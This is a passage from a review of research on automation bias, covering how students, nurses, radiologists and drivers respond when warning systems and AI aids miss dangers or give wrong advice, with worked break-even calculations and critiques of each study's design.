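The break-even sensitivity from the theory section depends on which unaided baseline is used. If the baseline is 3%, no sensitivity is high enough for the aid to break even, because the aided students got about 6% of events wrong even after a correct announcement. If it is 18%, the rate for ordinary events, the aid breaks even at a sensitivity of roughly 64%. Real detectors often miss dangers that people also find hard to see. Planting events that are easy to see is therefore a good way to show that an aid has changed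 people's behaviour, but it gives a poor estimate of how many dangers they would miss at work.

### Prescribing with alerts that fail

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, used a task much closer to real work. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient had a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was unsafe for that patient, for example because the dose was wrong or it interacted badly with another drug. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. The students were supposed to leave out the unsafe medicine, and could check a standard drug reference at any time.

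For three patients, the system had no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, an alert appeared whenever a student prescribed the unsafe medicine. For the last three, the system failed to show that alert and instead gave a false alert about a safe medicine. The assignment of patients to conditions was random.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Failed alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
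| Scenarios in which the student missed the unsafe medicine | 159 of 324 (49.1%) | 28 of 338 (8.3%) | 277 of 356 (77.8%) |
| Scenarios in which the student left out a particular safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The first row has all three miss rates that the break-even condition needs: 49.1% unaided, 8.3% after an alert and 77.8% when no alert appeared for the unsafe medicine. The system helps if its sensitivity is greater than

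(77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3) = 28.7 / 69.5 ≈ 41%

These students would therefore miss fewer prescribing errors with alerts than without them if the alerts caught more than 41% of errors, even though the students miss more than three-quarters of the errors that the system doesn't flag. If the alerts caught 90%, the students would miss about 15% overall. In the experiment, the alerts worked for about half of the errors, just above the 41% threshold, and the students missed 44% of errors with the system and 49% without it.

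The threshold is this low largely because the students did badly on their own. Suppose an experienced prescriber misses only 15% of errors unaided, and a failed alert adds the same 28.7 percentage points. If the miss rate after an alert stays at 8.3%, the system needs a sensitivity of 81% to break even. Hospitals therefore can't use 41% as a standard for buying software.

The calculation also leaves out the harm from false alarms. When the system wrongly flagged a safe medicine, students usually didn't prescribe it, so a patient who needed it would have gone without. Counting every kind of mistake, including slips in copying out a dose, students made slightly more with alerts (1.05 per patient) than without them (0.99).

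Every failed alert came with a false alarm, so the 77.8% is the miss rate after a false alarm rather than after no alert at all. A student who had just dealt with one alert may have assumed that it was the patient's only problem. Another part of the experiment supports this explanation. In a third of the scenarios, looking at drug information triggered an interrupting task, and students who did not trigger it were left out of that part of the analysis. Without alerts, 84 of the 120 students triggered the task. When the alert failed, 116 did, and 79% of them still missed the unsafe medicine.

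Nearly everyone consulted the drug reference, which is not what we would expect if the students had stopped checking. The false alarm included a link to the reference, and many students presumably used it to read about the wrong medicine. But the false alarm could also have made some students suspicious of the system, in which case they would have missed even more errors with no alert at all. The experiment can't separate these effects.

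The experimenters also told the students that early tests had found the alerts "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check. The alerts were actually wrong for half of the patients who had them. Each student saw only six patients with alerts and had little chance to discover this, so the experiment partly measured reliance on the experimenters' word. A hospital creates a similar situation when it passes on a supplier's accuracy figure to its staff, but the effect could be much larger or smaller if staff heard something less reassuring.

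The participants were novices, and only 7 of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. Their mistakes harmed nobody. Participants did not always follow correct alerts, and some overrode one with a note that the dose was the patient's usual one.

Neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines changed how often students missed an error after a failed alert. The students missed errors even though they had no second task alongside the prescribing, whereas the 1993 study found that complacency disappeared when people had nothing else to do. The difference may be due to how much effort checking takes. People can check a gauge at a glance, but to check a prescription they have to look up a drug and compare the entry with the patient's history. Lyell and colleagues mention the difficulty of verification as a possible cause, and according to the theory of rational checking, a laborious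 check discourages people just as a competing task does.

### False alarms against misses

Lyell and colleagues gave their students false alarms and misses together. Researchers at the University of Illinois tried to separate the effects of the two in experiments with simulated drones. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. A third group's alerts gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. An eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked.

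| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time until the first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time on the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

In quiet periods, every group caught every failure. When they were busy inspecting a target, pilots whose alerts were prone to false alarms caught fewer than half of the failures, although an alert had sounded for nearly all of them. They took almost as long to look at the gauges as pilots with no alert at all. Their miss rate after an alert had risen above the unaided baseline, so no increase in sensitivity could have made the system worthwhile. (With ten failures per pilot and about ten pilots in a group, the percentages are rough.)

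Pilots whose alerts tended to miss failures, by contrast, looked promptly when an alert sounded, and between alerts they spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots who had no aid. Even so, when busy, they also caught far fewer failures than the unaided pilots.

Meyer's theory, in which false alarms weaken compliance and misses weaken reliance, predicts most of this pattern, but not that pilots with many false alarms would look at the gauges twice as much in quiet periods as pilots with perfect alerts. An earlier drone experiment by Dixon and Wickens found signs of the same effect but did not have enough data to establish it.

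*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and missed failures. Thirty-two students steered continuously while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of which contained a failure. One group had an alert that caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another had an alert that never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

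The first alert gave false alarms but never missed a problem, so students could have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded. While it was silent, however, they steered worse than students with a perfect alert or no alert, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They also took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts, compared with 0.41 seconds for the group with the perfect alert. False alarms had weakened both reliance and compliance. Misses weakened only reliance, and students with the miss-prone alert responded to it as quickly as the perfect-alert group did.

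Dixon and colleagues offer several possible explanations. People notice a false alarm at once but can overlook a miss, so false alarms may give them a general impression that the system is no good. The sounds themselves may also be distracting, or people may glance at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert. The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right.

In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment with red and green lights, false alarms had likewise weakened reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) found this effect in people's response times and in how much evidence they needed before deciding, but not in their own ratings of confidence, so a questionnaire would not have detected it.

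Students with the miss-prone alert in Dixon and colleagues' experiment overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed. The corresponding figures were 41% in Skitka's experiment and 78% in Lyell and colleagues'. People can evidently keep checking, at least for 40 minutes, when they know that their alert misses most failures. But such an alert is nearly useless, and a useful one gives people much less reason to check because it misses little.

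Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave almost the opposite advice. Their student pilots steered while watching a display of nearby aircraft, and an alert warned them of possible collisions. In the first experiment, the standard alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms over 80 aircraft. In the second, an alert with a lower threshold made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately.

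The quality of the alerts probably explains much of the disagreement. Wickens and Colcombe's alert was right 75% of the time, while those in the other two experiments were right 60% of the time. Wickens and colleagues estimate that an alert stops being useful when its accuracy falls below about 70%. An alert that sounds on four out of five normal trials would make almost anyone distrust the whole system. One that sounds for about half of the harmless aircraft is still annoying, but pilots may find that they can stop checking the display while the alert is silent.

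These results don't show where a designer should set the threshold of a real alarm. Failures were common in these experiments, occurring on half of the trials in Dixon and colleagues' study. When danger is rare, false alarms outnumber true ones by far more than any of these students experienced. Misses and false alarms also had similar weight in the laboratory, because both just lowered a student's score. On a forklift, a false alarm delays the driver by a few seconds but a miss may kill a worker, so a setting with worse average performance could still be safer.

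### Does more automation make recovery harder?

Automated systems can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry one out, and engineers say the degree of automation is higher when the machine does more of these. A reversing camera that warns by vibrating an armband only collects and analyses information, whereas an automatic emergency brake also chooses an action and carries it out. Some researchers believe that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the system works but makes people cope worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

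In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea, which rests mainly on their own meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and checked whether performance followed the same order. The average rank correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, which only nine experiments had measured. (A value of +1 would mean that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse.)

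The correlation after a breakdown was much stronger, at −0.90, when systems that only inform people were compared with systems that also choose or carry out an action. Designers would most like to use this finding because it suggests where to stop automating. But the evidence for it is very limited, because only two of the experiments that made this comparison measured performance after a breakdown.

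Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among professionals. In a full-scale control-room simulator, crews of nuclear operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief equipment, by hand and with three degrees of automation from a computerised system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did no worse, and they scored higher on a measure of situation awareness, their grasp of what was going on in the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. They had argued before, in a response to the researcher David Kaber, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple systems cannot predict how people will perform with complex ones.

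Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve failed, but the automated procedure system kept working throughout, and a working aid might well help a crew manage a broken valve. This is a serious objection for anyone interested in warning systems. The experiment is like a test of how drivers respond to a pedestrian while the camera works perfectly, from which we would learn little about what happens when the camera misses one.

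Their other objections vary in strength. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the supposed trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what those readings were, and an experienced operator may know which readings matter without knowing their values. Eight crews may have been too few to detect a real difference. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, although this is weaker evidence than their measured performance. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open for complex work.

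The argument then turned to what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) contends that researchers have defined the term too narrowly or too broadly, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. The challenge has some merit. If failure means only that a device has broken, then a camera system has not failed when it misses a worker in a protective suit because it was never trained to recognize one. The system is working as built, but the driver still gets no alert.

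The meta-analysis has a similar weakness as evidence about warnings. Its measure of performance after a breakdown covered cases where the automation stopped altogether and people had to take over its task, which is closer to an announced outage than to a missed alert. It counted omission errors under situation awareness, where the average correlation with the degree of automation was −0.29 and results varied considerably between experiments. This literature offers designers tentative guidance on whether to add automatic braking to a collision warning, but less on how far to rely on the warning itself.

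### Scripted aids and AI

The failures in these experiments came from a script, even in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing system. This makes the results less dependent on any particular technology, since a student who hears no alert can't tell whether a neural network or a list of times in a file is responsible. But a real detector can miss several events in a row for the same reason, and experiments that scatter failures among the trials don't reproduce this.

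There is less direct evidence on newer systems. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe research on overreliance in modern AI-driven workplaces as limited. Recent experiments have started to return to the older questions. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), for example, compares false alarms and misses using an imperfect decision aid for avoiding collisions between drones.

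Tan and colleagues consider automation that becomes less reliable without notice, which is close to a silent failure. They describe people having to infer the change from a few scattered and partly random errors while doing their own work. In most of the experiments above, the aid was as good at the end as at the beginning, so a participant who had formed an accurate opinion of it could safely keep that opinion. A driver whose camera is slowly getting dirtier needs to keep revising their opinion of it. An experiment on this would need to measure how many people the camera misses before the driver starts to look around again.

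## Simulations and test tracks with nurses, doctors and drivers

Most people in the laboratory experiments were students, and even those who prescribed medicines had not yet qualified. Professionals might cope better when a warning system fails, because a radiologist can recognise a tumour without software and an experienced driver has braked for obstacles thousands of times. Researchers have tested this with records of real patients, in driving simulators and on a test track. Experience gave people some protection against wrong advice, but even very experienced people missed more when the software failed to point out a danger.

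### Nurses and a misleading risk score

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, ran one of the larger tests and describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical cases from intensive care. For each patient, participants looked at a display of vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern on a scale up to 10. They did well if they rated emergency patients high and the others low.

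The nurses worked with four versions of the display. The first had no AI. The second showed the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. The third had annotations that highlighted relevant data, and the fourth had both the percentage and the annotations. Nurses performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

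These percentages compare the change in nurses' concern with how well the same group told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, so they are not error rates. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 4, the loss is 100% of the gap. A loss of 120% would lower the rating to 3.4, and the nurses would be less worried about this patient than about a typical non-emergency patient. A gain of 60% would raise the rating from 7 to 8.8.

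The annotations made little difference when a prediction was also on the screen, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar that "swept everything else away", Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Annotations alone affected the nurses in a similar way to predictions, but less strongly.

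Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that the AI changed how the nurses thought about the patient. They don't think the nurses were lazy or had consciously handed the decision to the AI. Their follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was right, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a nurse who had handed over the decision would also fail to notice a bad prediction. The result for annotations alone is better support, because annotations swayed the nurses' judgement without giving an overall verdict to defer to. The red bar's strong effect, however, looks a lot like deference. Both could be happening, and measuring how long nurses spent on each part of the display would help to tell them apart.

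The nurses and the AI had different strengths. The AI did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, which in theory is the ideal situation for a second opinion. The benefit disappeared because the nurses abandoned their own judgement on those easy cases after seeing a misleading prediction.

A wrongly low percentage on the screen could affect a nurse quite differently from a missing alert. On a ward, a nurse may have no reason to open a patient's chart if no alert has sounded, whereas everyone in this test had to look at every chart. But a nurse who does open the chart without an alert sees no red bar that might mislead them. The test therefore doesn't show whether a missing deterioration alert would do more or less harm than a misleading score.

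### Testing people and software together

The nursing study used a method called joint activity testing. Researchers choose cases on which the software's performance ranges from very good to very bad, have people work through the cases with and without the software, and examine how the person and software perform together as the cases get harder. Morey and Rayo say in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to help predict what will happen in situations outside the test.

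An average over all the cases could easily hide the harm. Suppose every prediction either improved the nurses' performance by 60%, like the best ones in the study, or worsened it by 108%, like the worst. The nurses would then do better on average with the AI as long as more than about 64% of its predictions were good. If 90% were good, the average gain would be about 43%, and a hospital that saw only this figure would not know that the AI had made one patient in ten nearly impossible for its nurses to judge correctly.

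To decide whether to buy the software, a hospital also needs to know how often the bad predictions occur on its own wards, which a test with deliberately chosen cases cannot show. Testing many participants also does not make up for including few patients. With ten cases, the results for the most misleading predictions must depend on a few patients at most, and different patients might have given a noticeably different figure. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the method is slow and expensive and takes considerable expertise, which probably explains why the sets of cases are small.

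### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Breast screening is a closer test of how people respond when a warning system stays silent, because the software that radiologists used before modern AI put no marks on a mammogram when it found nothing suspicious. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 British film readers, 12 of them radiologists, examine mammograms from 60 women with the software's help. Thirty of the women had cancer. The software had marked the cancer in 10 of them, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

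The readers found so few of the cancers that the researchers suspected the cases were just too hard. To check, they gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers, who did not use the software.

| Share of correct decisions | With software | Without software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
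| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard, since readers without software recalled fewer than half of the women with unmarked cancers. But readers with software recalled only about a fifth. Six senior readers later looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers with software recalled 33% of the women with unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%.

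Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results. The readers with software also did nine percentage points worse on correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. That difference could be chance, or those readers could have been less skilled or more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting it from the 25-point difference for unmarked cancers leaves 16 points, a rough but more cautious estimate of the harm done when the software fails to mark a cancer.

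On the mammograms, marks in the wrong place seem to have done less harm than no marks, possibly because a false mark kept the reader from dismissing the case as normal. The two sets of cancers differed in difficulty, though, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the prescribing experiment, by contrast, false alerts may have distracted students from the real problem.

The readers also had an outdated idea of how good the software was. They had all used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. Alberdi and colleagues had chosen the cases so that the change would be hard to notice, which makes the study close to an experiment on silent failure. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire. Four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier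 trial because fewer of them were distracting.

The absence of marks also helped readers correctly clear more of the healthy women whose mammograms had none. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took an unmarked mammogram as reassurance, which can be sensible when the software marks most healthy women's mammograms and few women have cancer. It was overreliance here because the software now missed two-thirds of the cancers.

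### The same result with modern AI

A similar test with a current commercial AI product gave a similar result. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of about 14 years' experience, examine 60 cases without AI and then, at least six weeks later, the same cases with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

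The same people read the same cases both times, so differences between two groups of readers cannot explain the fall. But everyone read without AI first, so the order might explain it. With AI, readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, which raised their median specificity on those cases (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) from 21% to 39%. If readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, that would explain both the fall and this rise. A better design would have had half of the readers start with the AI.

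Eye tracking gave some clues about what had changed. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) a second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues' explanation that readers searched less and so failed to detect the tumours. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. An average over the whole image could hide that a reader never looked at the tumour. Readers may also have seen the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, as Alberdi and colleagues had reason to believe some of their readers did.

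AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately, according to RSNA (2025), the radiological society that published the work. This shift of attention could improve average accuracy while making tumours outside the flagged areas harder to find.

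Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers prioritize reducing misses, since readers can dismiss false marks. They add that this should not mean more marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Because of the threshold trade-off, a manufacturer would need a better detector to reduce misses without adding marks.

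### When the screen gives a wrong answer

Some imaging software offers a diagnosis or a grade instead of marking a spot. When it is wrong, the reader has a specific answer to dispute. Studies of these errors often appear alongside studies of missed cancers under the name automation bias, but they measure how people respond to bad advice, and people may respond differently when the software fails to give a warning.

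In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience.

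| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half of the time. The difference between the columns includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions, as well as any harm from wrong ones. The study can't separate the two because, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, it had no readings without suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would grade 50% of these mammograms correctly on their own, for example, about half of the 60-point difference would be lost help and the other half harm from the wrong suggestion.

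In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) had 13 American physicians examine 750 still images from pregnancy scans with and without software from Sonio, a company some of the researchers are affiliated with. The software gave an answer for each abnormality it could assess. With it, the physicians' sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5%, and they raised fewer false alarms. When the software missed an abnormality, the physicians followed it in 70% of cases and overruled it in 30%.

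Morisset and colleagues see the 30% as a sign that people and AI work well together, with the AI prompting physicians to look again at difficult images. That reading is generous, because the same physicians found 54% of all abnormalities without AI. If the images the AI missed were of ordinary difficulty, the physicians would have found more than 30% of those abnormalities on their own. The images may well have been harder than average, in which case 30% could be as good as or better than the unaided result. Settling this would require the physicians' unaided results on exactly those images.

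When the software missed an abnormality, it displayed "Not Suspected", which is an explicit wrong verdict. But it could assess only eight kinds of abnormality and displayed nothing about any others, and the researchers did not tell the physicians which eight. Physicians could report other problems, but the comparison excluded those reports, so the headline figures would not show whether the software made physicians less likely to notice problems outside its scope.

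### What experience and training can do

The best evidence that expertise protects people comes from the results by experience in Dratsch and colleagues' study, but those results concern wrong answers, not missing ones. A very experienced radiologist who sees a grade that doesn't fit the picture can check that grade, but when the AI marks nothing, the radiologist has to search the whole picture without its help. Taib and colleagues' readers were experienced and still missed far more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after an update.

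They were experienced in reading mammograms, though, and had used AI very little. Perhaps people learn to handle the absence of a warning after working with a system for some years. The theory gives little reason to expect this, since users seldom find out about misses. AI Frontiers also says that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The nursing study offers little evidence on this point, because only 12 of its 462 participants had a licence.

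In a more encouraging French experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they would correct a first reader's mistake were about twice as high when that reader was the AI, so they evidently did not defer to the AI more than to a colleague.

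Most of the extra corrections were of false alarms. Across human and AI first readers, the second readers rejected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 marks where the AI had correctly found a cancer. The AI and the human first readers had found about the same share of cancers, but sensitivity after the second reading was 85.2% with an AI first and 90.7% with a human first.

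Sánchez describes the one relevant test of training specifically about AI. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with a language model. For half of them, the researchers put serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the rest. The training therefore did not make them immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the study had no untrained group to compare them with. The errors were again bad advice, so the course's effect on noticing a missing warning remains untested.

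Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice but were led to believe it came from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If the source makes little difference, experience in weighing colleagues' opinions should also help physicians weigh an AI's advice. Ordinary medical training seems less likely to prepare them for a monitor that has stopped detecting problems, because it can look the same as one that has found nothing, whereas a colleague who has stopped paying attention usually looks different from one who has checked.

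### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Most of the driving studies involve cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. These cars automate more than a collision warning does, but the driver must similarly notice dangers that the system does not handle.

Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia had people drive about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports that drivers with automation rated their awareness of the situation higher than drivers without it did. They also travelled further before reacting to hazards, whether predictable, such as a car with its indicator on, or surprising, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. An employer who asks drivers whether they still feel in control with a new system could therefore get a reassuring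 answer from people who have become slower to react.

The researchers attribute this to drivers trusting the car more and watching less. Not having to steer may be another cause. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* points out that steering normally links the eyes and the hands, since drivers look where they are about to steer. When the car steers itself, this link breaks down. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead but drove less steadily after taking back control. Drivers with only a warning system still steer, so this second cause should not affect them.

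Looking at the road is not enough either. In 2018, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, all of them at Volvo Cars, published a test with 76 drivers who supervised a highly reliable car on a test track. After 30 minutes without trouble, the vehicle in front suddenly moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders from the car effectively kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. (The other 55 avoided it, according to Ljung Aust (2020), in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a presentation by one of the researchers.)

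Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers need to understand that they have to act, and that neither watching the road nor holding the wheel guarantees this understanding. After the car had handled everything for half an hour, a driver could see the obstacle and still expect the car to handle it. In a related test-track experiment, a more automated car prompted drivers to take over before they reached the same kind of obstacle, and none of them crashed. These drivers could evidently avoid the obstacle when told that doing so was their responsibility.

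The figure of 28% may overstate overreliance, because a driver might reasonably choose to run over a garbage bag rather than swerve. Measuring how much harm the automation did would also require comparing these drivers with others who met the same object while driving for themselves.

The result matters for warning systems because engineers often try to prevent complacency by checking where people look. A forklift driver can look in the right place, see a shape in the mirror and still fail to act while waiting for the armband to confirm that it is a person. Drivers with a warning system may be less prone to this than those in the Volvo test, because they don't expect the camera to brake for them. But radiologists don't expect their software to recall a patient either, and some apparently let the absence of a mark overrule what they had seen.

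### How test conditions change behaviour

Failures are far more common in these tests than at work. In Taib and colleagues' set, 14 of the 60 cases, or 23%, contained a cancer that the AI had missed. If 1% of women screened had cancer and the AI found 90% of those cancers, a radiologist would see such a case once in every 1,000 women. Test participants who see so many misses might become wary, and then the test would underestimate their reliance at work. Alberdi and colleagues' questionnaire suggests that some people don't notice even when misses are very common.

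How common cancer is also affects how often radiologists miss it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 together in a test. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work, where cancer was rare, than in the test.

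Unaided readers therefore probably do better in a test than they would in practice. Software that alerts reliably could be more useful to tired readers who expect to find nothing than it appears in a test full of cancers, and a large Swedish screening trial did find more cancers with AI support than without. But readers who rarely find a cancer may also be more willing to trust the software when it flags nothing. Evans and colleagues found that the unaided miss rate rises when cancer is rare. How much harm overreliance does depends on whether the miss rate when the software flags nothing rises by more or by less, which their result doesn't show.

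Participants know that nobody will get hurt in these tests. The mammograms come from women whose diagnoses are already known, and drivers on a test track can assume that the researchers will not expose anyone to a fatal accident. Some people will take less care than they would with a real patient or a child in the road, while others will take more because they know that someone is recording their decisions or filming their eyes. There is no good reason to assume that these effects cancel out.

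The medical tests also required an answer for every case. The nurses had to rate all ten patients and the radiologists had to decide about every woman, so nobody could skip a case because the software had not flagged it. A nurse responsible for a whole ward may not open a patient's chart until the next scheduled check if no alert sounds, and will miss signs of deterioration because she has not looked at them.

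## Technical tests of where warning systems miss danger

In the experiments so far, researchers usually decided in advance what the warning system would miss and then watched how people coped. Engineers can also test a system on its own to find out which dangers it misses in practice. They are testing for robustness, which is how well a system keeps detecting danger when conditions differ from those its makers built and tested it for. A system that isn't robust can still score well on average if most of the test resembles the conditions its makers planned for.

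### Reflective strips at night

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a report by the American crash-testing organisation the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers tests of systems that brake automatically as well as warning the driver. When these systems fail, the person hurt is a pedestrian who never chose to rely on them.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. The street lighting was off, at 10 lux, or at 20 lux, the level that federal guidance recommends for crossings. The table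 gives the average share of its speed that each car, using dipped headlights, lost before reaching the dummy.

| Car and street lighting | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
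| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one, so cars of that year could pass this test. Without street lighting, the Honda didn't slow for any outfit, and darkness alone could explain those failures. At 20 lux, however, the strips affected its braking. The Honda slowed by 39% for a dummy in plain black but didn't slow at all for the same dummy with strips.

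These averages are rough. Kidd and Spivey made at most three runs in each condition and stopped early when the result looked settled. A 50% speed reduction could mean that the car stopped in half the runs or that it hit the dummy at half speed every time. The oddest figures, such as the Honda doing worse for white clothes under brighter light, may be due to chance. The zeros for reflective strips are harder to dismiss as chance, because they recur in two cars at all three light levels.

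Kidd and Spivey don't know why the strips caused trouble. They suggest that the software may have registered separate bright segments instead of a whole human form, and that its detection algorithms may be "too brittle" for variations in how people look. They also suspect that the standard test dummies contributed, since the dummies have to meet detailed requirements and may encourage carmakers to design for them.

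Human drivers have the opposite reaction to the strips, because the strips' movement makes a walking person easy to recognise. A driver who keeps watching for pedestrians can therefore make up for most of what the system misses, but one who leaves that to the car loses the benefit of the strips. Kidd says people should keep wearing reflective clothing for this reason, according to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025).

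### A later test with real workwear

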